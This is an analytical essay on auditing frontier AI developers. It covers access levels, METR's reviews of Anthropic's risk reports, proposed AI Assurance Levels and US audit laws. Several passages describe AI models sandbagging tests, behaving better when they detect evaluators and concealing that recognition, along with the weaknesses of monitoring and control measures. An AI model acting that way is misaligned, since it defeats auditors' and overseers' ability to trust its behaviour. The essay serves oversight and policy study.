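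"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that an audit with only black-box access is not rigorous, and that auditors should publish their access and methods because readers need both to interpret a result.

The premises don't all support the same remedy. The first also applies to white-box methods, which are better only in degree because they can't test every input either. A company can largely deal with the second by letting auditors query the model with the filter off. For the third, an auditor needs the training data more than the weights. The case for access to the weights rests mostly on the sixth premise, and it is hard to rebut there because an auditor who can't fine-tune the model can't test what a thief could do by fine-tuning a stolen copy.

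Critics can object that access is dangerous, because each outsider who can reach the weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, an auditor could run white-box methods through an interface on the company's computers and never hold a copy of the weights. This protects against theft much better than against leaks, since auditors could still disclose what they have read.

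Deep access also takes a lot of work and expertise. The company has to build the interface, its engineers have to explain unfamiliar systems, and few outsiders have the skills to use the interface or the explanations. That is a good reason to save white-box work for claims that depend on it, like the one about weapons, but a poor one for withholding documents, which take much less work to provide.

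Later the same year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) replied in part by defending black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Outputs are evidence about the system itself, unlike a company's description of how it built the system. The auditor can also try situations that have not yet come up. Because the method doesn't depend on a model's design, an auditor can run the same test on different companies' models, or every day on one product, with less risk to the company's secrets. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a minimum need not be enough. But the paper goes too far in treating black-box results as guaranteed to match behavior in practice. The auditor may be given different settings than customers get, and a model may behave differently if it picks up signs that it is being tested.

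Experience since then mostly supports Casper and colleagues' view that black-box tests are insufficient. When Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, this time with visible reasoning, and ran a small number of tests. It no longer treated its own tests as the main evidence and relied primarily on what it already knew of earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied, namely scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR used these records and the interview to fill the gaps left by its tests, and did not examine the model's weights. Unlike white-box testing, this approach left METR dependent on the quality of Anthropic's own testing, since it could not have rerun 212 benchmarks in ten days.

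### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control has long faced the same difficulty. A country that wants to prove it has no secret weapons must let inspectors look around, but an inspection thorough enough to reassure the other side may also reveal enough to help an enemy plan an attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to disarmament agreements. The fear is reasonable, since newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

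The details about an AI developer that would convince an auditor are often the ones a competitor or an attacker would most like to have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for not publishing everything relevant to safety, and its examples include details of computing power and training. Unlike rival states inspecting each other, however, AI developers need not be inspected by someone who works for a rival, so they mainly have to worry about where the information goes after the auditor has seen it.

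Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for "managed access," a country being inspected for a suspected violation may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, have the inspectors choose a sample of buildings to inspect, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in some other way. AI audit contracts would benefit from the same rule, because otherwise a company could refuse access without offering the auditor an alternative.

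Developers can also protect their secrets by controlling who reads their material and where. Gomez and colleagues list clean rooms among their options for internal auditors, along with tiers of access and limits on how long and how fast someone can read. A clean room is a controlled space where people can examine material but can't take it away. American courts use something similar in patent cases when one company's experts have to read another's source code. The experts typically work on a secured computer with no internet connection and can print only a limited number of pages. Some court orders also bar them from helping to write patents in the same field for two years, because they could still use what they remember.

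Another drawback of on-site reading is that the evidence stays with the company. If someone challenges a finding a year later, the auditor can't go back to the files without the company's permission, and a second auditor can't check how the first one interpreted them.

A company can also insist that auditors be vetted, and background checks make sense for anyone who will see how to defeat a weapons filter. But vetting can give the company a say in who audits it. Countries may reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in 2023 Iran used that right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. An AI developer with the same right could exclude the auditors who had questioned it most effectively in an earlier audit. A safer contract would let the developer object only on stated security grounds and have someone else rule on the objection.

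Fewer people learn a company's secrets if only part of the audit team sees them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The whole team could draft the questions beforehand, so that auditors who never see the files still help decide what to look for. However, they would have to trust their colleagues' answers, and a mistake by the two or three people who read the files would be hard for anyone else to catch.

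Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, 2026, combines several of these methods. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. The company describes the access as similar to an employee's and wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

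The first large publication after the announcement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

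*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what such secrecy can hide. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was consistent with these figures, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close they were to 2. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

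Redaction doesn't always matter this much. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Such a statement lets readers know roughly how much of the reasoning is missing, which they may not be able to tell from the redacted report alone.

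### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show more clearly what confidential material adds, because each report also had a public version for comparison. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions and gave further evidence in writing and in conversation. In March 2026, while reviewing the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

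Two months later METR showed that an auditor can accept a company's conclusion while rejecting its reasons. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

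The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. A third is that if a model did misbehave, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Those safeguards include automated monitoring of how Anthropic's staff use the models.

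*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses this case for METR. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its employee-like access, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments.

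Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

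The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The verdict still held, because it did not depend much on monitoring, but it is likely to hold for less time. A reader of the public report could believe that Anthropic had two good protections, weak models and strong monitoring. If the monitoring is weaker than it looked, protection depends more on the models' limited abilities, and those abilities grow with each release.

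The reviewers learned this from a document that Anthropic wrote, with examples that Anthropic selected, so their review fell far short of an audit of the monitoring itself. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different section but drew on much deeper access, including the private report and extensive other data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. To test the monitoring in the same depth, a reviewer would need to choose their own sample of the monitoring logs and check whether the examples missing from the public report were typical.

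## The proposal for four levels of assurance

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report reached similar verdicts on very different amounts of evidence. Someone who reads only the verdicts can't tell how much checking was behind each. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to fix this. Every audit report would state a level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers know how confident the auditor is in the conclusion and what the auditor took on trust.

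An assurance level describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with great confidence at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor, or find at AAL-1 that nothing is obviously wrong. Brundage and colleagues mostly use examples of favorable conclusions because they expect companies to fix many problems before the auditor publishes.

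The idea comes from older kinds of auditing, which distinguish "limited" assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance. AAL-1 corresponds to limited assurance and AAL-2 roughly to reasonable assurance. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where a country must be able to rely on a finding even if its rival takes every chance to cheat.

### What each level involves

At the company with the cyberattack filter, an AAL-1 team would spend a few weeks sending attack requests to several versions of the model, with the filter on and off. It would also read an overview of the safeguards, interview a few key people and collect signed statements from managers about how the company trained the model. The team would notice if the model wrote working attack code or the filter failed badly. On most other matters, including whether the company has other models, the team would rely on what the company told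 it.

An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditors would rerun a sample of the company's filter tests to check whether it had run them as described. They would read the record of the release decision and ask staff in several departments how launches happen in practice. They would look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and compare a statistical signature of the model they tested with that of the model customers get. These checks should catch a company that was careless or that published only the best of several results.

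AAL-3 auditors would stay for years, with the right to examine any model and to follow launch decisions as managers make them. At AAL-4, inspectors would also visit data centers at short notice and take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, and several audit teams would work independently. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

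| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| **Access to systems** (each level adds to the one before) | Several model versions through an API, with reasoning text and output probabilities; filters on or off | Gray-box access; samples of logs and training data; computing records; all safeguards removable | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs and computing records | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; weights and live settings open to inspection |
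| **Access to the organization** | Organization chart, signed statements, key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any process, decision or relevant employee; internal messages about safety | Full access for several teams; inspections at short notice |
| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red teaming; document review | Rerunning company tests; extensive red teaming; checks for sandbagging; comparing policy with practice | Automated monitoring; study of models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation; chip testing; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring itself |
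| **Example conclusion** | Three weeks of API testing gave no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release rule for this launch | The auditors see all major training runs, and computing records rule out hidden ones above an agreed size | Hardware and cryptographic evidence shows that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
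| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic safeguard failures | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and systems without safeguards |
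| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that need skilled testing to bring out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| **Who audits** | One evaluation organization or a small team | Accredited organizations, with a lead auditor and specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors, overseen by an outside body and not paid by the company | Accredited lead auditors and many subcontractors, probably with government involvement |
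| **Estimated cost** | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **When the authors thought it feasible** | Already in January 2026 | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough guesses, and the two later dates assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example companies that in the past year had a system no more than three months behind the best. They don't say which companies should go further, since that depends on how much harm a mistaken audit could do and how strongly a company is tempted to cut corners.

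### When auditors stop assuming honesty

An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the areas sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. This approach works well for catching carelessness. Suppose the company with the filter has records of 100 launches, and managers skipped the filter test in ten of them. An auditor who reads 20 records at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one skipped test. But if the managers left those ten launches out of the register, or wrote false records of the skipped tests afterwards, the auditor could read every record and still find nothing wrong.

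At AAL-3 the auditor no longer makes that assumption. Everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, so managers can't steer the auditor toward the parts that look best. The auditor sees launch decisions as they happen, which gives the company less time to change its account of them, and checks what the company says against computing records that would be difficult to falsify consistently. An outside oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

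The proposal takes this approach partly because financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. It concludes that an AI audit scheme must either state that it doesn't cover some kinds of deception or have unusually deep access, laborious testing and strong penalties for misrepresentation. AAL-1 and AAL-2 in effect take the first option, and the higher levels attempt the second.

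AAL-3 still requires some trust, because the auditors assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Someone who believed the company would cheat whenever it could would not rely on an AAL-3 finding when the stakes were very high.

The model could also mislead an auditor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit, and warned that auditors would eventually need methods to rule this out. In August, as Krywko reported, the nonprofit lab Transluce found that frontier models adapt their behavior to the person they think they are talking to. Their answers tended to be more cautious when that person appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average and are not evidence of scheming. But older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning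 text that they had recognized the person, and newer ones no longer do. So even if a company is honest and gives an auditor accurate access, the model could behave a little better for auditors than for customers.

### How findings expire

A finding about the cyberattack filter describes the filter as it was when the auditor tested it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to repeat each check about as often as the thing it examines changes. Governance, safety culture and incident procedures change slowly, so a deep examination once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Product settings and users' behavior can change within hours, so software would monitor them continuously and alert the auditor when a system went outside agreed limits. The schedule would also depend on the risk and the assurance level.

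The auditor could then issue a "live certification" listing the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the filter's settings and how customers reach the product. It would also define in advance what counts as a material change.

Suppose any change to the filter's threshold counts as material under the certificate, and an engineer relaxes the threshold. The monitoring software would record the change, and the certificate would drop to a lower status until someone reviewed the change. The auditor would rerun the thousand test requests, and if the filter still blocked 99% of them, the certificate could return to its old status. The company would also have to announce planned changes, so a review could often begin before customers were affected. In a simpler version, each certificate would just have an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues imagine a public website, run by an oversight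 body, that shows each company's current audit conclusions, updated after material changes.

Other industries do something similar. Organizations with information-security certificates have to maintain their safeguards and correct weaknesses, and an aviation organization that no longer meets the terms of its approval has to apply for an amendment. But AI developers change their products far more often, and nobody has agreed on how big a change should trigger a new review. If the threshold is very low, the certificate will be under review most of the time.

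With a high threshold, the auditor can miss a gradual decline. Suppose the auditor treats a drop of half a percentage point as material, and the company makes five changes that each lower the filter's block rate by 0.3 points. No single change triggers a review, but the filter now blocks 97.5% of attacks instead of 99%, so two and a half times as many get through. The auditor can avoid this by comparing each new result with the original audited one instead of the previous day's.

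Ideally, auditors could notice changes without relying on the company's reports. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early project that checks through an API whether a model's "fingerprint" has changed, which might reveal that a company had swapped the model. But there has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect a change to a filter or to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An auditor who wants to know whether a filter has changed will need the company's configuration logs or will have to keep testing the filter.

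The proposal leaves a gap at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 conclusions go out of date quickly, but in their account of the levels, limited continuous monitoring starts only at AAL-2 and automatic downgrading only at AAL-3. An AAL-1 report should at least have a short expiry date.

### What the proposal automates

Brundage and colleagues expect AI auditing to depend heavily on automation because it has to grow much faster than financial auditing did.

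Most of the automation in the proposal is for monitoring. At AAL-3, software would track models' behavior, detect drift in it, track which systems are in use, and check the company's use of computing power for signs of undisclosed training. A data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, could carry continuous reports from a data center on whether it was still running an audited model or had started training a new one. The company and the auditor would agree beforehand on exactly what information could be sent.

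An auditor reading the proposed AI-written summaries of sensitive material might learn that two biologists objected to a launch, but not see the technical details of their objection. Summarizing is riskier to automate than an alarm, because the AI system has to judge what can be left out, and a bad summary could omit the reason the objection mattered.

Cryptography could sometimes make a summary unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data. For example, it might prove that a model has a certain statistical property while keeping the weights secret. Researchers are working on such proofs for properties like privacy and fairness, but the proofs need too much computing power to be practical at large scale.

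In this design, people still do most of the work that requires judgment. They interview staff, assess the safety culture, review major decisions and inspect buildings. They also do open-ended red teaming, which Brundage and colleagues consider essential for finding weaknesses that a structured test would miss. If software detects that the filter's threshold has changed, a person decides whether the company is still as safe as the certificate says. A lead auditor takes responsibility for the scope, conclusions and reporting of the whole audit.

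### How the dates have held up

AAL-1 was easy to predict because METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report already counted as AAL-1. Similar work has since become fairly regular. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026 (February to March and August to October), along with reviews of developers' own assessments and reports on individual models.

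The forecast for AAL-2, early to mid-2026, was somewhat optimistic. METR's pilot assessment at four developers examined AI agents inside the companies, which a typical AAL-1 audit would leave out. But its assessment window ran only from February 16 to March 16, and it covered one kind of risk. The months-long work inside companies that AAL-2 requires came later. METR's arrangement at Anthropic dates from October. On November 16, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or human control during training, testing and internal use at OpenAI.

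Apollo's pilot is long enough for AAL-2 and in some ways deeper, but much narrower. For example, the plan does not include checking how well OpenAI protects its trade secrets or whether it follows its release rules. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors that day. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

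Brundage and colleagues said that AAL-2 would require investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. Progress has been more visible on protecting secrets. In January, the only confidential tests in secure hardware they knew of were on small models that were not in commercial use. AVERI's pilot, which Carly Tryens reported in August, used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides first approved the code, and hardware attestation let them confirm that this code was running. AVERI's encrypted test questions and Google's encrypted model weights then entered a secure enclave at Google. AVERI used previously unused questions from an industry safety test, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

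The method prevents a company from training its model on the questions and the auditor from copying the model. But AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. Testing a single model is also only a small part of AAL-2.

Standard methods are further behind. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as disclosing conflicts of interest and limits on access. Brundage, whose colleagues at AVERI helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard".

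An AAL-3 audit by early 2027 now looks unlikely. At that level, auditors need the authority to examine any system or decision, but Anthropic can decline METR's individual requests, and OpenAI has limited what Apollo may examine. Both arrangements could develop into something like AAL-3, and Brundage and colleagues list embedded auditors as a way to monitor a company continuously. United States regulators do something similar at large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. Either company could probably begin an AAL-3 audit within a few months by removing these limits, but neither has announced a plan to do so.

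AAL-4 is still a research project. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted a workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. The program, which FAR.AI described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), included secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, repeating a company's computations to check them, and physical sensors. AAL-4 would need many of these techniques, and they are unlikely to all be ready for use across a frontier company by late 2027.

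As of December 2026, no published audit of a frontier developer appears to have stated its AAL. Evaluators have instead described the limits of their work in words. METR's report on the four companies opens with the dates of the assessment and a statement about redactions. Apollo Research has an agreement that allows it to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI. A careful reader can learn more from these descriptions than from a number from one to four, but they make it much harder to compare audits of different companies.

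### Objections and replies

The boundaries between the levels are vague. AAL-1 may last "a small number of months" and AAL-2 lasts "months (at least)", so a three-month audit could be either. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 access black-box, but it includes reasoning text and output probabilities, which they elsewhere class as gray-box. The proposal also has no clear rule for mixed cases. For example, METR's near-employee access at Anthropic suggests a high level, but the company's rights to refuse and redact suggest a low one.

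Another scheme from the same month has stricter rules. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) rates each stage of an AI system's life from 1 to 4 and gives the whole system its lowest stage rating. If the assessor can't see enough to judge one stage, the overall rating is 1. Two assessors with the same stage ratings would always agree on the overall rating. But a 1 means inadequate access, while a 2 means that the assessor had enough access and found that the system didn't meet basic industry expectations. The scale therefore combines the assessor's access and findings in one number, whereas the AALs keep them separate. Brundage and colleagues could adopt the lowest-rating rule without the scale, by giving an audit the level of its weakest part.

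The paper describes the levels as preliminary sketches and calls for an oversight body to define them more rigorously. Brundage writes that the paper offers "only a vision" and that auditors need a more detailed "gold standard". This is reasonable for a first proposal, but it means a regulator could not yet write "AAL-2" into law and expect everyone to know what it required.

A more precise definition wouldn't guarantee a good audit. The levels mostly describe what auditors receive and how much work they do, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the problem in its title. An auditor with every log but no clear question could learn less than one with twenty records and a good question. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026), writing for the audit firm BABL AI, makes the related complaint that the framework exists but the field needs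 the right content to put in it. Nobody has shown that AAL-2 conclusions are correct more often than AAL-1 conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to start finding out, such as having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and measuring how often auditors agree. Until somebody does this, the levels are a plausible ranking of effort, but the confidence attached to them is a guess.

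The largest developers can easily afford a few million dollars a year, so cost is a weaker objection for them than for smaller ones. The fee also leaves out the time of the company's own engineers. Brundage and colleagues reply that a cheap, low-level audit is appropriate where a mistake would do little harm, and that automation should make audits more efficient. They also expect audits to help companies win customers. Brundage told Kahn that large businesses may demand audits of the models they buy, and that insurers could require an audit before covering companies that depend on AI. But some developers don't sell much to businesses, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that market pressure alone would be enough. They want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, and to specify the level of assurance for the most sensitive uses.

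For now, a shortage of auditors may limit auditing more than a shortage of money does. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized evaluation organizations and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They thought this was probably enough, with help from academics and others, to cover the industry at the lower levels, but not enough to audit every developer at the highest ones.

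The most serious objection is that AAL-1 would be the easiest level for a company to buy, and people who see "independently audited" in an advertisement can't tell whether the auditors spent three weeks or three years. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call AAL-1 an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

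Brundage and colleagues reply that an AAL-1 audit is still better evidence than a company's own assessment, and that every report should state its level, its scope and anything it excluded. They also oppose giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits. Brundage adds that pressure to meet unrealistic deadlines could lead auditors to produce "zillions of low-grade audits".

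Stating an audit's level helps only readers who know what the levels mean. Others may take "AAL-1" for the top grade, or think that a company with an AAL-3 audit is safer than one with an AAL-2 audit. A plain sentence would be harder to misread: "We tested one product for three weeks and relied on the company's word about everything else."

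## Audit duties in laws, codes and company pledges

None of the laws and pledges on frontier AI uses the assurance levels, and few require an audit. As of early December 2026, Illinois is the only US state whose law requires frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, and that duty starts in 2028. Six companies have told the White House they will hire one by December 31, 2026, but missing that date would not break any law. Most other rules concern what a company must publish. For example, a company may have to describe its use of outside evaluators, but it can comply even if they do little work.

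### Reporting duties in California and New York

An earlier version of California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, would have required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The duty would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to *SB 53*, an analysis of that version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers had removed the audits by September, and the committee's analysis of the near-final bill lists them first among the provisions removed or weakened to answer the bill's opponents.

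The law that passed applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe the company's approach to "using third parties" to assess both these risks and its safeguards. When the company releases a new model, it must also summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. Neither provision entitles evaluators to access or sets a standard for their work.

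New York's RAISE Act is similar, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the use of third parties among the topics a framework must cover, and the amended text from the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe in detail how it handles their use. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks a Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Josephine Schwab, a researcher in AI governance, points out that a company using rigorous evaluators and one using careless consultants would both satisfy this requirement.

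In 2026 California also passed two laws about auditors. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, AB 1405 creates a state registry and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for verification organizations. California will therefore control who may audit an AI company, although it does not require frontier developers to have an audit. Virginia's law only requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors.

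### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The act copies much of California's law, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue. It adds an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having "no analog in California or New York law".

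A developer must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the thresholds, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the result. The auditor does not need a license but must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety.

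The Illinois act limits the audit to compliance with one section, which covers the company's framework, its transparency reports, its summaries of risk from internal use and the honesty of its public statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so an auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedure for responding to incidents, but need not check whether it told the state about every one.

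Suppose the company with the cyberattack filter put its release rule into its framework, and managers then waived it for one launch. The auditor would have to describe the deviation in the report, explain the reason for it and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and state whether the company "substantially complied". The auditor does not have to say whether blocking 99% of test requests was a sensible target.

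The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company published. The text does not mention staff interviews or direct use of the models, so an auditor who wanted either might have to argue for it. The company can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it. The audit provisions don't require the company to provide an unredacted report, but lawmakers evidently expected that officials might sometimes get one, because the public-records rules mention unredacted reports in the officials' possession.

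The audit provisions do not mention automated tools. An auditor could presumably use them, since the report has to describe the audit's methods, but the report must also name the people involved and carry a lead auditor's signature. The restrictions on copying may matter more in practice, because if a company won't let documents leave its premises, the auditor can't upload them to an outside AI system and would have to run any automated tool on site. The act also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify. This would make it easier to compare different companies' claims using software, but wouldn't show whether the claims are true.

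### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would go much further, but it is still a bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, according to Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the same day.

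The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two audit duties. One is an annual compliance audit, with wording very close to the Illinois text. It would apply to developers that in the past three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, which would have to meet minimum federal requirements. The auditor would have access to "materials, records, personnel, systems", and so could interview staff, which the Illinois text leaves unclear.

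The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The organization would judge whether the developer's frameworks, governance and safeguards are adequate, and assess risks from models that the developer uses only internally.

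"Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. At least the company did not write this standard, but it will be very hard to apply because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model helps someone cause a disaster. A model that promised enormous benefits could also pass with a risk that most people would find alarming.

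The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed or redacted METR's October review. If the verifier decided that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

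The public would get a redacted version of the report. Officials who thought the company had redacted too much could ask the Under Secretary to compare that version with the full text. Both the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could see the unredacted report and the evidence behind it.

The bill does not mention AI auditors, but it leaves room for them. A license applicant would file a plan listing the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it intends to use and explaining how they will keep pace with the models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organization's license if progress in AI made its methods obsolete. That could eventually push verifiers toward automation, because a team of people may not be able to examine everything a large developer does in six months. But the plan would also have to list the qualifications of the people doing the work,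 and a senior person would have to certify that each report is accurate and leaves out nothing important.

The bill would bar states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. Companies would have a year from enactment to hire a compliance auditor, so even if the bill became law in January 2027, they would have until January 2028, when the Illinois audit duty begins.

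OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that this was the company's first endorsement of a federal audit mandate. OpenAI also has its own federal blueprint, but it is a policy proposal and does not require anyone, including OpenAI, to have an audit.

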